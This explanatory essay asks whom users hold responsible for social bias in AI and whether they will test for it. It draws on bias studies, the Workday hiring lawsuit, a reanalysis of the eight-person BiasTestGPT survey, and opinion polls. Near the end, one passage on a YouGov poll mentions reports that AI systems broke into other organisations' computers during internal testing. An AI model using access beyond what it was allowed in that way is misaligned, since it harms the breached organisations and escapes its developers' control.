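# Who should keep AI free of social bias: users' views on responsibility and their willingness to test for it

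## Social bias in AI and the ways to share out responsibility for it

Social bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic difference in how an AI system treats or portrays people from different groups, such as genders or races. It is a pattern across many outputs, so a single odd output does not establish it. Researchers have found such patterns in systems including search engines, housing websites and hiring systems, as Shen, DeVos and colleagues recount in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021).

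Someone has to look for these patterns and correct them. The candidates include the companies that build AI, the organisations that deploy it and the individuals who use it. Which of them can do this depends largely on whether the bias is visible.

### Bias that a user can see and bias that an applicant cannot

When a chatbot writes a short story about a nurse, the nurse will most likely be a woman. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, Talukdar and Salmani (2026) had ChatGPT write 360 stories about people at work, using a prompt that mentioned no gender. The main character was female in 36 of the 40 stories about nurses and male in 31 of the 40 about civil engineers.

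Those stories came from GPT-3.5, an old model, and newer models write more female characters. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models from 2024 and early 2025 for 75 stories about each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only 5. But the ranking of occupations by their share of female characters matched people's stereotypes more closely than it matched actual employment in the United States.

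Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found much the same in OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes a saved version from each stage of training. Every later stage raised the odds that a character was female, and by the end they were about three times their starting level. But the stereotypes persisted. Compared with the odds for an artist, the odds that a character was a woman were 7.4 times as high for a nurse and 0.23 times as high for an engineer. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports a wider gender gap for prompts in Persian than in English, with almost no women among the engineers in either language.

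A user who asks an AI for a story can read the result, and can ask for ten more if one is too little to judge by. Sometimes a single text is enough to show bias. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a continuation of a sentence about "the nurse and his partner" in which the nurse becomes a woman called Sarah, though the nurse stayed male in most of the continuations. Still, users do not always notice bias or recognize it as bias. Talukdar and Salmani surveyed 100 students, of whom 41% said they had personally experienced bias from an AI system and another 37% were unsure.

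A hiring tool that rejects one group more often is much harder to catch. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and showed each one 24,024 pairs of invented candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. They differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, passed the White-named candidates on to a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often.

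An applicant disadvantaged by that gap would have no way of knowing, because a real applicant has one name and receives one answer. The model gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of the pairs. In the 1,396 pairs where its answers differed, the Black-named candidate got through 443 times. Salary estimates present the same difficulty. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had models estimate pay for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. One model's estimates averaged $899 more for the male versions, although on any single résumé the difference could favor either version.

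We also cannot assume which group a model will disadvantage. In the test by Gao and colleagues, every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant racial gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. These were general-purpose models following a short instruction, so the results may not apply to the screening products that employers buy.

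### From the builder of a hiring tool to the rejected applicant

A lawsuit in California over one such product illustrates the parties involved. Workday, a software company, sells a recruiting system with a feature that compares an applicant's résumé with the job posting. Workday is the developer, meaning the company or person that builds an AI model or system (called a "provider" in EU law). A product can have more than one developer. Workday acquired two other features in the dispute, one that ranks applications and one that resurfaces past applicants, when it bought another firm, HiredScore, in 2024.

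An employer that buys the system and screens applicants with it is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system into use. By Workday's count, more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Each decides whether to turn on the disputed features and how to configure them. The recruiter who reads the results is a user, an individual who uses an AI system. Researchers sometimes call the whole employer a "user" as well, which blurs the distinction between organisations and individuals.

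An affected person is someone an AI system's output is about, who may never have used the system. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Mobley alleged more than 100 rejections by companies on Workday's platform, often within minutes of applying. Applicants like Mobley fill in a form but never operate the screening tool, and many do not know there is one. Experts cited in Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) give this lack of awareness as a reason so few have sued.

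The chain is shorter with a chatbot, because the same company often builds the model and runs the service, and the person who reads the biased story is the one who asked for it. The stories may also affect people who did not ask for them, such as the women in engineering whom they leave out.

### Who has the duty, who is to blame and who can find the bias

Calling someone "responsible" for a biased tool can mean that they had a duty to prevent the bias or that they are to blame for the harm it did. Discussions of responsibility also tend to assume that they were able to find the bias, which is a separate question.

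In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) distinguish forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to prevent a future harm, from blame, which is the judgement that someone is at fault for a harm that has happened. Neglecting the duty can lead to blame. Accountability, by contrast with both, is an arrangement under which a named party must answer for a result and can face consequences. The public can blame a company for years without any such arrangement.

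There are good grounds for giving the hiring tool's developer a duty to test it, because the developer knows the product best and a flaw can reach thousands of employers at once. Workday accepts some of this, and says that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The employment lawyers whom Sellers cites hold that deployers have a duty as well, and that an employer must vet the tools it buys even if the vendor advertises them as free of bias.

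Suppose a developer tests its hiring tool carefully and finds no bias, but an employer then sets the tool to mark down breaks in employment, which screens out people who have been ill. The developer has arguably done its duty, and the fault lies with the employer. Workday has defended itself in roughly this way. In a November 2026 court filing, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026), and a spokesperson said that customers keep full control of their hiring (ITPro, *‘The claims in the suit are false’*). The plaintiffs reply that the software itself discriminates. Judge Rita Lin let most of their claims proceed in June 2026 but has not yet ruled on whether the tools discriminated.

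The applicants have so far had little success in getting the data they need to find bias. They asked the court to make Workday hand over its own bias-testing data, but a magistrate judge refused in May 2026, ruling that the data was confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected it in order to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The judge also refused to make Workday provide the employers' records of who had applied, because under Workday's contract those records belong to the customer (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The people who may have been harmed therefore have neither the developer's test results nor the employers' applicant records. They did win access to documents about the make-up of Workday's own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools on its own applicants.

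According to Bot Mutiny, Workday questions the plaintiffs' claims because the plaintiffs describe the same experience, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at the nearly 500 that had not. This similarity also illustrates how little applicants can learn from a rejection.

The answers are different for the chatbot, because any user can find the bias in a few minutes but only the developer can retrain the model. It is debatable whether being able to find a bias creates some duty to look for it. A person who can easily expose a harm seems to have a reason to do so, but the company earns money from the product, and the user would be doing the company's quality control for free.

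### What a bias test involves

Bias testing means giving a system chosen inputs and comparing its outputs across social groups. The experiment by Gao and colleagues is a full example, and a user's own test of a chatbot would follow the same steps.

1. Choose the groups. Gao and colleagues compared Black with White candidates and men with women. Keita and colleagues used six racial or ethnic groups, among them Arab applicants, whom earlier studies of language models had seldom included.
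2. Write matched inputs, which are identical except for the sign of group membership. In a résumé the sign might be a name; in a request to a chatbot it might be "he" in place of "she".
3. Collect the outputs. Every input goes in with the same instruction, and the tester records what comes back. Gao and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no".
4. Compare. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to the White-named candidate alone in 953 pairs and to the Black-named candidate alone in 443. The difference, 510, divided by 24,024 pairs gives the gap of 2.12 points.

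The comparison should also rule out chance. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs that the model split. With b = 953 and c = 443, the statistic (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) is about 186. If the model had no leaning either way, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty.

The first two steps require social knowledge. A tester has to know which groups might fare badly and what identifies a person as a member, and these markers are unreliable. Keita and colleagues point out that a name can also suggest education, income and citizenship, and that "Mrs." reveals marital status as well as gender. When they checked their own materials, four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American ones in only 48% of answers. Professional teams also overlook biases. Shen and colleagues describe one that worked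 for months on gender and racial bias in an image-captioning system, and learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". They attribute part of the problem with expert audits to auditors who lack the background or experience to know where to look.

Collecting the outputs requires technical access, but seldom to the source code. A matched-input test needs only a way to send inputs to the running system and see the results, so an ordinary account is enough for a chatbot. To test a hiring tool, an applicant would have to send employers many pairs of fake applications. If the tool behaved like GPT-3.5-turbo, a test with 20 pairs would produce about one pair in which the two applications got different decisions, and there would be nearly a one-in-three chance that the difference ran opposite to the tool's overall bias.

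Comparing takes some statistics and some judgement about what counts as fair. For example, someone has to decide whether women should make up half of the engineers in a chatbot's stories or the same share as in the actual workforce. Chen and colleagues compared their stories with the workforce and with popular stereotypes, and neither benchmark is obviously right.

In a user-driven audit, ordinary users search for harmful AI behaviour, alone or together. Shen and colleagues call this "everyday algorithm auditing" and stress that it grows out of normal use and that users decide for themselves what to pursue. A bias bounty is more organised. It is a contest that rewards outsiders for finding bias in an AI system.

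### Two questions to ask of users

Whom do users hold responsible for keeping AI free of social bias, and will they give their own time to testing for it?

Researchers often approach the first question by asking respondents to rate a statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), with 3 as neutral. Talukdar and Salmani gave their students the statement that AI algorithms can be biased; 43% chose 5, 46% chose 4, 10% chose 3 and 1% chose 1. Researchers may report the share who agreed, here 89%, or the mean, 4.30. The mean hides the spread, because a mean of 3 can come from a group that is entirely neutral or from one split evenly between 1 and 5. The respondents were 100 students at one Canadian university, 71 of them men, so the figures illustrate the scale but are a poor guide to what the public thinks.

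The second question is about how people act. A questionnaire cannot observe this, so it records stated willingness, which is what people say they would do.

A small study asked the same eight people who is responsible for keeping AI free of social bias and whether they would test for it, but a person's answer to one question does not determine their answer to the other. Someone who thinks the duty is entirely the developer's may still test a chatbot, out of curiosity or because they doubt that the company will. Someone else may rate individual responsibility at 5 and never run a test, because they lack the time or cannot access the system that worries them, such as a hiring tool. Of the students who answered Talukdar and Salmani's item on audits, 81.4% agreed that AI systems should undergo equity audits before public release. The item did not specify who would carry out the audits, and agreeing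 with it did not commit students to helping.

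## A study that asked eight people both questions

*BiasTestGPT* (Kocielnik, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lets non-programmers test a language model for social bias. Eight volunteers tried it and rated four statements about bias in AI. One statement was about whether preventing bias is the developers' duty, and another was about the volunteers spending some of their own time on testing.

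The team, based at the California Institute of Technology and the chip company Nvidia, mostly wanted to find out whether the tool worked. Their 42-page paper covers the four ratings in little more than a paragraph. But because only eight people took part, readers can work out their answers almost exactly from the averages and test statistics given there.

### How the tool scores a language model

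A tester first names two social groups and two sets of attributes. To test whether a model associates men with mathematics, the tester might enter "man" and "brother" for one group and "woman" and "sister" for the other. The attributes might be "math" and "physics", which are stereotypically male, and "poetry" and "novel", which are stereotypically female. ChatGPT then writes sentences that each combine a group word with an attribute. The tool discards any sentence that doesn't contain both words, and it discarded about 37% of them in the team's trials. For each sentence that remains, ChatGPT writes a second version with the other group's word.

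One such pair is "The man was very good at math" and "The woman was very good at math". The tool compares the probabilities that the model being tested assigns to the two sentences. GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave the sentence about the man the higher probability, which counts as a stereotyped choice. With the wording "performed very well in math", the same model gave the sentence about the woman the higher probability, which counts as an anti-stereotyped choice.

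The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped version:

score = 100 × (stereotyped choices ÷ all pairs)

Kocielnik and colleagues show four generated sentences about math. GPT-2 medium chose the stereotype in three of them, a score of 75%. An unbiased model would score 50%, but some participants were unsure whether a perfectly fair model should score 50% or 0%.

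In pairs about poetry or novels, the stereotyped version is the one about the woman. A model that always preferred "man" would choose the stereotype in every math pair and reject it in every arts pair, so it would score 50% if the test had equal numbers of both. The score therefore measures a link between gender and subject rather than a general preference for male words.

ChatGPT is used to generate varied test sentences. Earlier tests often relied on a few fixed phrases, and the result could depend on which phrase was used. With three hand-written templates about liking or being interested in math, GPT-2 medium chose the stereotype only once. The team picked these examples because the two methods disagreed on them, but across ten models, the generated sentences gave bias estimates only 3.1% higher on average.

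The researchers read about 1,500 of the generated sentences and marked 19.1% as possibly flawed. One of these was "The geometry of a man is very masculine", which doesn't help show who a model expects to be good at geometry. The team advises testers not to use the tool as their only measure of bias.

The tool was built for the models of 2023. It needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so it works on open models published on the website Hugging Face. It could not test ChatGPT, though it could use ChatGPT to write the test sentences.

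*Empowering Domain Experts to Detect Social Bias in Generative AI* (Jiang, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper, extended the approach to images. It presented BiasTestGPT alongside BiasTestVQA, a tool for models that answer questions about pictures. The abstract mentions no participants or survey, so the paper adds to the software but not to the evidence on what users think. The paper names social scientists, ethicists and specialists in gender studies as the intended testers.

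Later tools judge a model by what it writes. LangBiTe, described in *Mind the Language Gap* (2025), sends a model prompts about different communities and checks each reply against an expected unbiased answer. This kind of test may now be too easy. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) report that recent models have saturated the well-known bias tests, most of which have a model recognise stereotypes or complete set sentences. They instead used more than 650,000 open-ended stories by 23 models. These newer methods don't affect the two questions that the eight participants answered, although people's views of AI may well have changed since 2023.

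### Eight volunteers and forty minutes

Kocielnik and colleagues recruited their participants through posts on online platforms. All eight were in college or had graduated, and most knew little about how language models work. One said the names of the available models were "meaningless".

The paper lists four specialists in medicine, three in social science, one in psychology and one in liberal arts. That makes nine, but the statistics are consistent with eight sets of answers. Perhaps one person had two fields.

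The team did not pay the participants but let them keep their access to the tool. Each participant opened it in a browser and thought aloud while the researchers noted any confusion. In the first task, participants chose a ready-made bias, retrieved stored sentences and tested a model with them. In the second, they created a new bias test by entering the groups and attributes and having ChatGPT write the sentences. The two tasks together took 40 minutes on average. Participants then completed a survey and a short interview.

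The paper is not quite clear about when the participants rated the four statements. Its description of the procedure places the survey after both tasks, but the caption to the results refers to "initial" interest. The order matters because someone who has just spent 40 minutes finding bias in language models may be more worried about it than before. The instructions were to answer from general opinions, which would not have removed that influence.

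### What the eight people answered

The participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. One statement made "AI researchers or companies developing such models, not the users (such as me)" responsible for ensuring that bias is not an issue. The others covered concern, interest in testing AI that the participant might use, and willingness to spend "15-30 min of my time" on testing to help improve the AI.

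For each statement, the researchers ran a one-sample t-test, which checks whether an average differs from a fixed value by more than chance would explain. The fixed value was the neutral point, 3:

t = (mean − 3) ÷ (s ÷ √8)

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the answers spread around their mean. Because the paper gives both the mean and t, we can solve for s. For willingness, the mean was 4.0 and t was 2.65, so s² (the variance) is about 1.14. Only two sets of eight whole-number answers have a mean of 4 and that variance. For each of the other three statements, only one set of answers fits.

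| Statement | Mean | t against neutral | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing bias is the developers' responsibility, not the users' | 4.625 (printed as 4.6) | 6.18 | six 5s, one 4, one 3 |
| Concerned about social bias in AI | 4.375 (printed as 4.4) | 7.51 | three 5s, five 4s |
| Interested in being able to test AI for bias | 4.25 (printed as 4.2) | 3.99 | four 5s, two 4s, two 3s |
| Willing to spend 15 to 30 minutes testing | 4.0 | 2.65 | four 5s, four 3s; or three 5s, three 4s, one 3, one 2 |

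All eight participants were concerned about bias, and seven thought preventing it was the developers' job. Willingness to test for it had the lowest mean, but that mean was 4, which is "agree" on this scale. Either four or six participants agreed to give their time, at most one declined, and the rest were neutral.

Seven of the eight people agreed that developers, not users like themselves, should keep AI free of social bias, and at least four agreed that they were willing to do some of that work. At least three must therefore have agreed with both statements.

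### Testing the supposed trade-off

Kocielnik and colleagues noticed that willingness was weaker than the other ratings and suggested that this may point to a trade-off between concern about bias and people's own time. Their tests cannot establish that, because each one compares a single statement with the neutral point. The tests show that participants leaned towards agreement on all four statements, but the paper does not test whether willingness was lower than concern.

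The right test would be a paired t-test, which looks at the difference between each person's two answers:

t = gap ÷ √[(s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂) ÷ 8]

The gap is the difference between the two means, and r is the correlation between the two sets of answers. A correlation of 1 means that people who score higher on one statement score higher on the other in exact proportion. With eight people, t has to exceed 2.365 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

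The paper does not report r, but we can try every possible value. Between concern (mean 4.375, variance 0.268) and willingness (mean 4.0, variance 1.143) the gap is 0.375. The higher the correlation, the larger t becomes, so the most favourable case is r = 1:

t = 0.375 ÷ √[(0.268 + 1.143 − 1.107) ÷ 8] = 1.92

Even if the two sets of answers correlated perfectly, t would be only 1.92, below the 2.365 needed for significance, so the gap cannot be significant at any correlation. The answers in the table cannot correlate perfectly, because people could only choose whole numbers. Pairing them in the most favourable way gives a t of only 1.43, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that clear about one time in five.

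This doesn't prove that the participants were as willing as they were concerned, because a study of eight people can detect only large differences. Even with the most favourable matching, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about a quarter of a point in the opposite direction to a full point in the observed direction.

The gap between developers' responsibility and willingness to test is wider, at 0.625. It would be significant only if the correlation between the two sets of answers exceeded about 0.72. If the willingness answers were four 5s and four 3s, the correlation could not get above 0.54. If they were the more varied set, it could exceed 0.72, but only if the one participant who was neutral about the developers' duty was also one of the two least willing to test. People who placed the duty on developers would then tend to be more willing to test, but we would expect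 them to be less willing if people refused to test because they saw it as someone else's job.

Another, simpler explanation for the lower score is that the willingness statement, unlike those about concern and interest in being able to test, asked for people's time. People would probably rate a request for half an hour of their time lower than a statement of concern on almost any subject, so the difference may have little to do with bias in AI.

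### The wording of the statements and the choice of participants

The statement on responsibility combined two claims, that developers are responsible and that users are not. Someone who thought that developers should do most of the work and users a little had no good way to express this. Kocielnik and colleagues report the result as a belief that developers have the "primary" responsibility, but the word "primary" was not in the statement. A rating of 5 might have meant "mostly the developers" or "only the developers". The phrase "such as me" may have raised ratings, since agreeing with the statement excused the participant personally.

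The statement did not mention deployers, which for a hiring tool like Workday's are the employers. We therefore cannot tell from the 4.6 how the participants would have divided the duty between the vendor and its customers.

All four statements were also phrased so that agreeing was the concerned, helpful answer. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, and phrasing a few statements the other way round would have helped to reveal this. The statements on concern and interest gave ChatGPT as their example of an AI model. Some participants may have agreed with them because they were worried about ChatGPT, which the tool they had just used for 40 minutes could not test.

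How the team recruited its participants probably matters more than the wording. People who answer a post about an unpaid half-hour study of bias in AI are likely to care about the subject and have time for it. This would inflate all four ratings, willingness most directly, because taking part already required it. Willingness could be much lower among the general public. Even if we set recruitment aside, the 95% confidence interval for the mean willingness rating runs from 3.1 to 4.9, or from near-neutrality to near-unanimous enthusiasm. Larger surveys are a better guide to what the public thinks about responsibility, although few of them ask people to give any time.

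People often do less than they say they will, but the eight participants had already spent an average of 40 minutes testing models without pay, longer than the 15 to 30 minutes in the statement. However, they did this once, by appointment, with researchers watching and the tasks laid out for them. That doesn't show that they would do the same at home, unprompted.

The tool's later history gives little evidence of whether anyone did. The tool saves new test sentences to a public dataset, which had 7,236 sentences in the paper. On the Hugging Face page of the Anima AI+Science Lab, which hosts the tool, the dataset has about 8,660 rows and was last updated in March 2024. The page does not identify who added the extra rows, and the researchers may have added them. It also lists the app as "Sleeping", Hugging Face's label for a program that has paused after a period without visitors.

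The difficulty of using the tool may have played some part. Participants gave it 74.7 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, against an average of 68 for other software, though with eight people the difference is not significant. They gave it a lower score for ease of learning, 67.2, and the researchers concluded that a first-time user might need an introduction from an expert.

### What testing did to the testers

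After using the tool, the participants rated how much their own thinking had changed, again from 1 to 5. The highest average, 4.9, was for how much they now considered possible unfairness in AI, so seven of the eight must have given it a 5. Taking bias into account when using AI averaged 4.8, awareness of bias 4.5, understanding how AI can spread society's biases 4.4, and understanding AI's limitations and risks 3.9. The importance of using AI responsibly averaged 3.4, the only rating that did not differ significantly from neutral.

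Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the tool significantly improved awareness of bias, but the evidence is weaker than the scores suggest. The researchers did not measure awareness beforehand, so participants had to judge from memory how much their own had changed. There was no comparison group that spent 40 minutes reading about bias instead. Participants were also reporting to the team that had built the tool, which makes it awkward to say that little changed.

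Several participants found it useful to read the individual sentences behind a score. One of them noticed subtle bias in a sentence that called a Black person "articulate", which sounds like praise but can imply surprise that the person speaks well. The researchers had hoped that people outside computer science would contribute observations like this.

The same task made some participants uneasy. To test for a new bias, they had to type in the stereotype themselves, choosing a group and the unflattering attributes to link with it. Some felt as though they were expressing their own beliefs, even though they knew they were testing a model. The feeling was strongest when they did not belong to the group. One participant said, "I feel uncomfortable to make such a statement."

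The researchers' statement about willingness mentioned the time testing takes but not this burden. If the participants rated the statement at the end of the session, as the procedure indicates, they at least knew what the work felt like. A member of the public answering the same question in a survey would probably think only of the half hour.

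## What opinion surveys say about who should answer for AI

For its *March 2026 Variety Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 3,846 American adults, "Who should be primarily responsible for the safety of artificial intelligence?" 43% chose the companies developing the technology, 28% chose the government, 26% chose an independent or third-party body, and 4% chose "Other, please specify".

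Support for developers' responsibility looks much weaker in Verasight's survey than among the eight volunteers who tried BiasTestGPT, seven of whom agreed that preventing bias was the developers' job. But the volunteers were comparing developers with users, who were not on Verasight's list of answers. Anyone who thought individuals were responsible had to write that in under "Other", so at most 4% gave that answer. More might have chosen users if the list had included them, because people seldom write in their own answer.

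The list also left out deployers, so respondents could not say that an employer should answer for the screening tool it buys. And the question was about safety, which respondents could take to mean anything from bias to dangerous medical advice or AI-controlled weapons. Someone who wants an independent body to deal with weapons may still think developers should deal with biased hiring tools.

With a sample this large, the companies' lead is too big to be chance, but the two-point gap between the government and a third-party body could be chance. About 30% of people aged 50 or over chose a third-party body, compared with 21% of younger adults.

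Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) reports the same overall split among 2,840 registered voters, and the share who named companies hardly differed between the parties. Of people who had voted in a 2024 primary, 37% named companies, compared with 46% of other voters. Verasight suggests that politically engaged voters may trust AI companies less. Age may also explain part of the difference, since primary voters tend to be older.

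At least three-quarters of the respondents who gave companies the main responsibility also wanted the government to regulate them. In the survey of 3,846 adults, 43% named companies, and only 10% wanted "minimal" regulation of AI. Even if everyone in that 10% had named companies, 33% of all respondents would have both named companies and wanted some or significant regulation.

### Surveys that let people name users

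Some people name users as responsible when a survey allows it. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans about a fictional chatbot called Waso that goes wrong in everyday situations, such as a request for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. They also asked who should address the risks of generative AI. Participants most often named regulators (48.9%) and AI corporations (46.7%), while 11.6% named end users and 7.1% named the general public. The figures add up to 114%, so some participants must have named more than one party.

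Companies got about four times as many mentions as users. But bias was only a small part of the survey. Its 24 scenarios covered 12 kinds of failure, one of which was poor training data, including data that reflects society's biases.

Li and colleagues also found that participants knew about failures they could see in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often did not know about failures that start with the developer, such as problematic data collection. People who don't know how a developer gathers its data have less reason to hold it responsible for the results. Better-informed participants might have named companies more often.

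An earlier survey seems to point the other way. *Who is responsible?* (2024), by David, Choung and Seberger, asked 525 American adults about the responsibility of individual citizens, technology corporations and governments. According to the summary by Li and colleagues, respondents assigned significantly more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations.

One reason may be that the questions were about responsibility for *governing* AI. A citizen can help govern AI by voting, or by following the rules when using it, without ever testing a model. Respondents' belief in individual responsibility was related to their views on fairness, but we can't tell from this whether they had anything like bias testing in mind.

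Another possible reason is that people can hold several parties responsible at once if the question allows it. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, participants rated each party separately on a scale up to 100. The company averaged 70, the AI 49 and the patients involved 43. If participants had been able to name only one party, few might have named the patients.

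People also describe responsibility as shared when they answer open questions. In *Learning to Program Alongside AI* (2026), most of the German secondary school students wrote that politicians, companies and developers must share the responsibility for AI. One student included developers because they "can ultimately prevent problematic applications from being developed". Some students added users, mainly because they thought users should protect their own data.

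Smith (2026) argues in *Who should own AI?* that shared responsibility has a practical drawback for organisations that deploy AI, because calling something "everyone's responsibility" may leave no one in particular obliged to act. Smith bases this on a survey of 2,891 European leaders, but the survey was about workplace culture, and Smith applies it to AI by analogy.

People assign users far more responsibility when the users cause the harm themselves. In a July 2025 poll of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2025), 89% said that someone who alters an image in a way that harms another person should be legally responsible. These respondents were judging deliberate wrongdoing, which is not comparable to asking a chatbot for a story and getting one with a stereotyped nurse.

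Americans disagree about how much depends on the user of generative AI. Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* (2025) reports that 35% of 1,000 adults called generative AI a neutral tool and agreed that "it all depends on how it is used". Another 39% said it comes with built-in assumptions however people use it, and 26% were unsure. The belief in built-in assumptions fits the research on social bias, since the stereotyped stories came from prompts that mentioned no gender. People who consider AI neutral may be readier to blame the user's prompt.

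### Surveys about bias in particular

The Leadership Conference, a coalition of American civil rights organisations, asked about bias directly in May 2026. In its online survey of 1,000 adults, 75% supported a rule that any company using AI to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home must prove that the system does not discriminate by race, gender or disability. The rule would make deployers responsible for the proof, a group that Verasight's safety question left out. An employer that bought Workday's recruiting system, for example, would have to show that it does not discriminate.

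Fewer respondents, 66%, supported testing AI systems for racial and gender bias before anyone uses them in such decisions. The Leadership Conference describes this as testing by the government. Respondents could support both this policy and the duty for companies, and at least 41% must have done so, because the two shares add up to 141%.

Most Democrats (81%) and Republicans (72%) favoured making companies prove that they do not discriminate. Support depended more on whether people expected AI to affect them. Among those who thought AI would help them, 74% supported testing, compared with 68% of those who thought it would harm them and only 50% of those who expected neither. Overall support may be overstated, because the Leadership Conference campaigns on these issues and respondents could favour each policy without giving anything up.

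A larger survey found similar support for putting duties on employers. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a survey of 5,154 American adults conducted in July and August 2026. Of these, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Disclosure would tell applicants that a tool is being used, so they could ask about it, but it would not reveal whether the tool is biased.

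In Britain, 91% of people believe AI systems must treat people fairly, according to a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, reported by TechRound. There are probably few people who would disagree with that statement, and it doesn't specify who should be responsible for making AI fair.

The survey of Canadian students by Talukdar and Salmani is far smaller, but it asked about remedies as well as bias. In it, 81% wanted equity audits before release, and 70% chose "regularly auditing AI outputs" from a list of ways to address bias. About as many chose cleaner and more representative training data (71%) or training developers to recognise bias (68%). Fewer chose stronger policies (57%) or more transparent outputs (52%).

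Improving data and training developers better are clearly jobs for companies. But developers, employers, regulators or the students themselves could audit outputs, and the survey item did not specify who should. The 70% figure therefore shows that students wanted someone to keep checking, but it gives little indication of whether they would help. They may not have felt qualified to help, since many were unsure whether they had ever experienced bias.

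All but one of the 28 women agreed with audits before release, compared with 75% of the men, though the difference was not statistically significant. Fifteen of the 100 students failed a question that checked whether they were paying attention. Talukdar and Salmani included those students' answers, which makes any single percentage a little less reliable.

The survey also asked the students what would help them tell whether an AI system was biased, and only 34 wrote an answer. Five of these (about 15%) mentioned audits or controlled tests. Another five said that bias was unavoidable, including one who wrote, "The system is biased because people are biased."

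Talukdar and Salmani call this attitude "automation resignation" and worry that such students will be less likely to push for improvements. That is plausible, but the evidence is five short answers, which the researchers sorted by searching for keywords. People can also think bias will never disappear completely and still want companies to reduce it.

### What the builders of AI answered

In 2018, programmers most often said that people like themselves were primarily responsible for considering the ramifications of AI. The question was part of a survey of 100,000 coders in 183 countries by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Computer Weekly's *Coders feel responsible for impact of artificial intelligence on society* reports that 47.8% chose the people creating the AI, 27.9% a government or other regulator, 16.6% prominent industry leaders and 7.7% nobody.

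ADTmag (2018) opens by putting the creators' share at three-quarters, which contradicts its own breakdown, and also gives a figure of nearly 48%. The four shares add up to 100%, so the survey had no separate answer for users or for organisations that deploy AI.

Stack Overflow, quoted in Computer Weekly, said many of the programmers who wrote comments discussed systemic bias in algorithmic decisions, while few worried seriously about killer robots.

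Respondents to the same survey answered very differently about code with harmful results. According to Tech Monitor, 58% said that upper management was responsible, and only 20% said that developers were. The two results can be consistent, because "the people creating the AI" could include a programmer's whole company, whereas the other question made programmers choose between themselves and their bosses. Programmers may also be more willing to accept a duty to think about AI's effects in advance than responsibility for harmful code, which is closer to blame.

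*We are not Future-ready* (2025) is a study of 25 AI developers in Europe that asked about privacy rather than bias. Nine of the developers said that the government is ultimately responsible for protecting privacy in AI, eight named AI providers, four named end users and four named academia. Some of those who named users argued that companies will protect privacy only if customers insist on it. That argument applies poorly to a hiring tool, because the customer is the employer, and rejected applicants can't put pressure on the company by refusing to buy the tool.

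### How the choice of answers changes the result

Users got at most 4% of the answers in one survey and 12% in another, while respondents in a third gave them more responsibility than corporations. Some of this variation must come from differences in the samples and topics, but much of it probably comes from how the researchers set up the question. If the list of answers leaves out users, we can't know how many people would have chosen them. If respondents can choose only one answer, those who hold developers mostly responsible and users a little will be counted only under developers.

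After reports in 2026 that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible for such incidents. A majority (56%) chose the company "that built and deployed the AI system". Far fewer chose individual researchers or engineers (14%), the government or regulators (8%) or the company whose systems were breached (7%).

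Another 14% said they didn't know, so the reported answers account for nearly everyone. None of those answers named users, which makes sense for an accident inside an AI company. The leading answer treats the developer and the deployer as one party, which is also reasonable in this case. But we can't apply the 56% to a hiring tool, where the vendor and the employer are separate and blame each other.

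Questions that ask people to rank several parties preserve more information but are easy to misread. In March 2026, Verasight asked 1,000 American adults to rank four answers to the question of who bears the most responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) covers one of the four, the platform where someone posted the content. Only 12% ranked it first.

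The figures don't fully support the headline. Another 32% ranked the platform second, 34% ranked it third and 21% ranked it last. Its average rank was about 2.6, close to the 2.5 expected if people had ordered the four answers at random. Respondents who ranked the platform second or third may well think it shares the responsibility, and even ranking it last doesn't mean assigning it none. But 88% ranked something else first, so at least one of the other three answers was the first choice of 29% or more.

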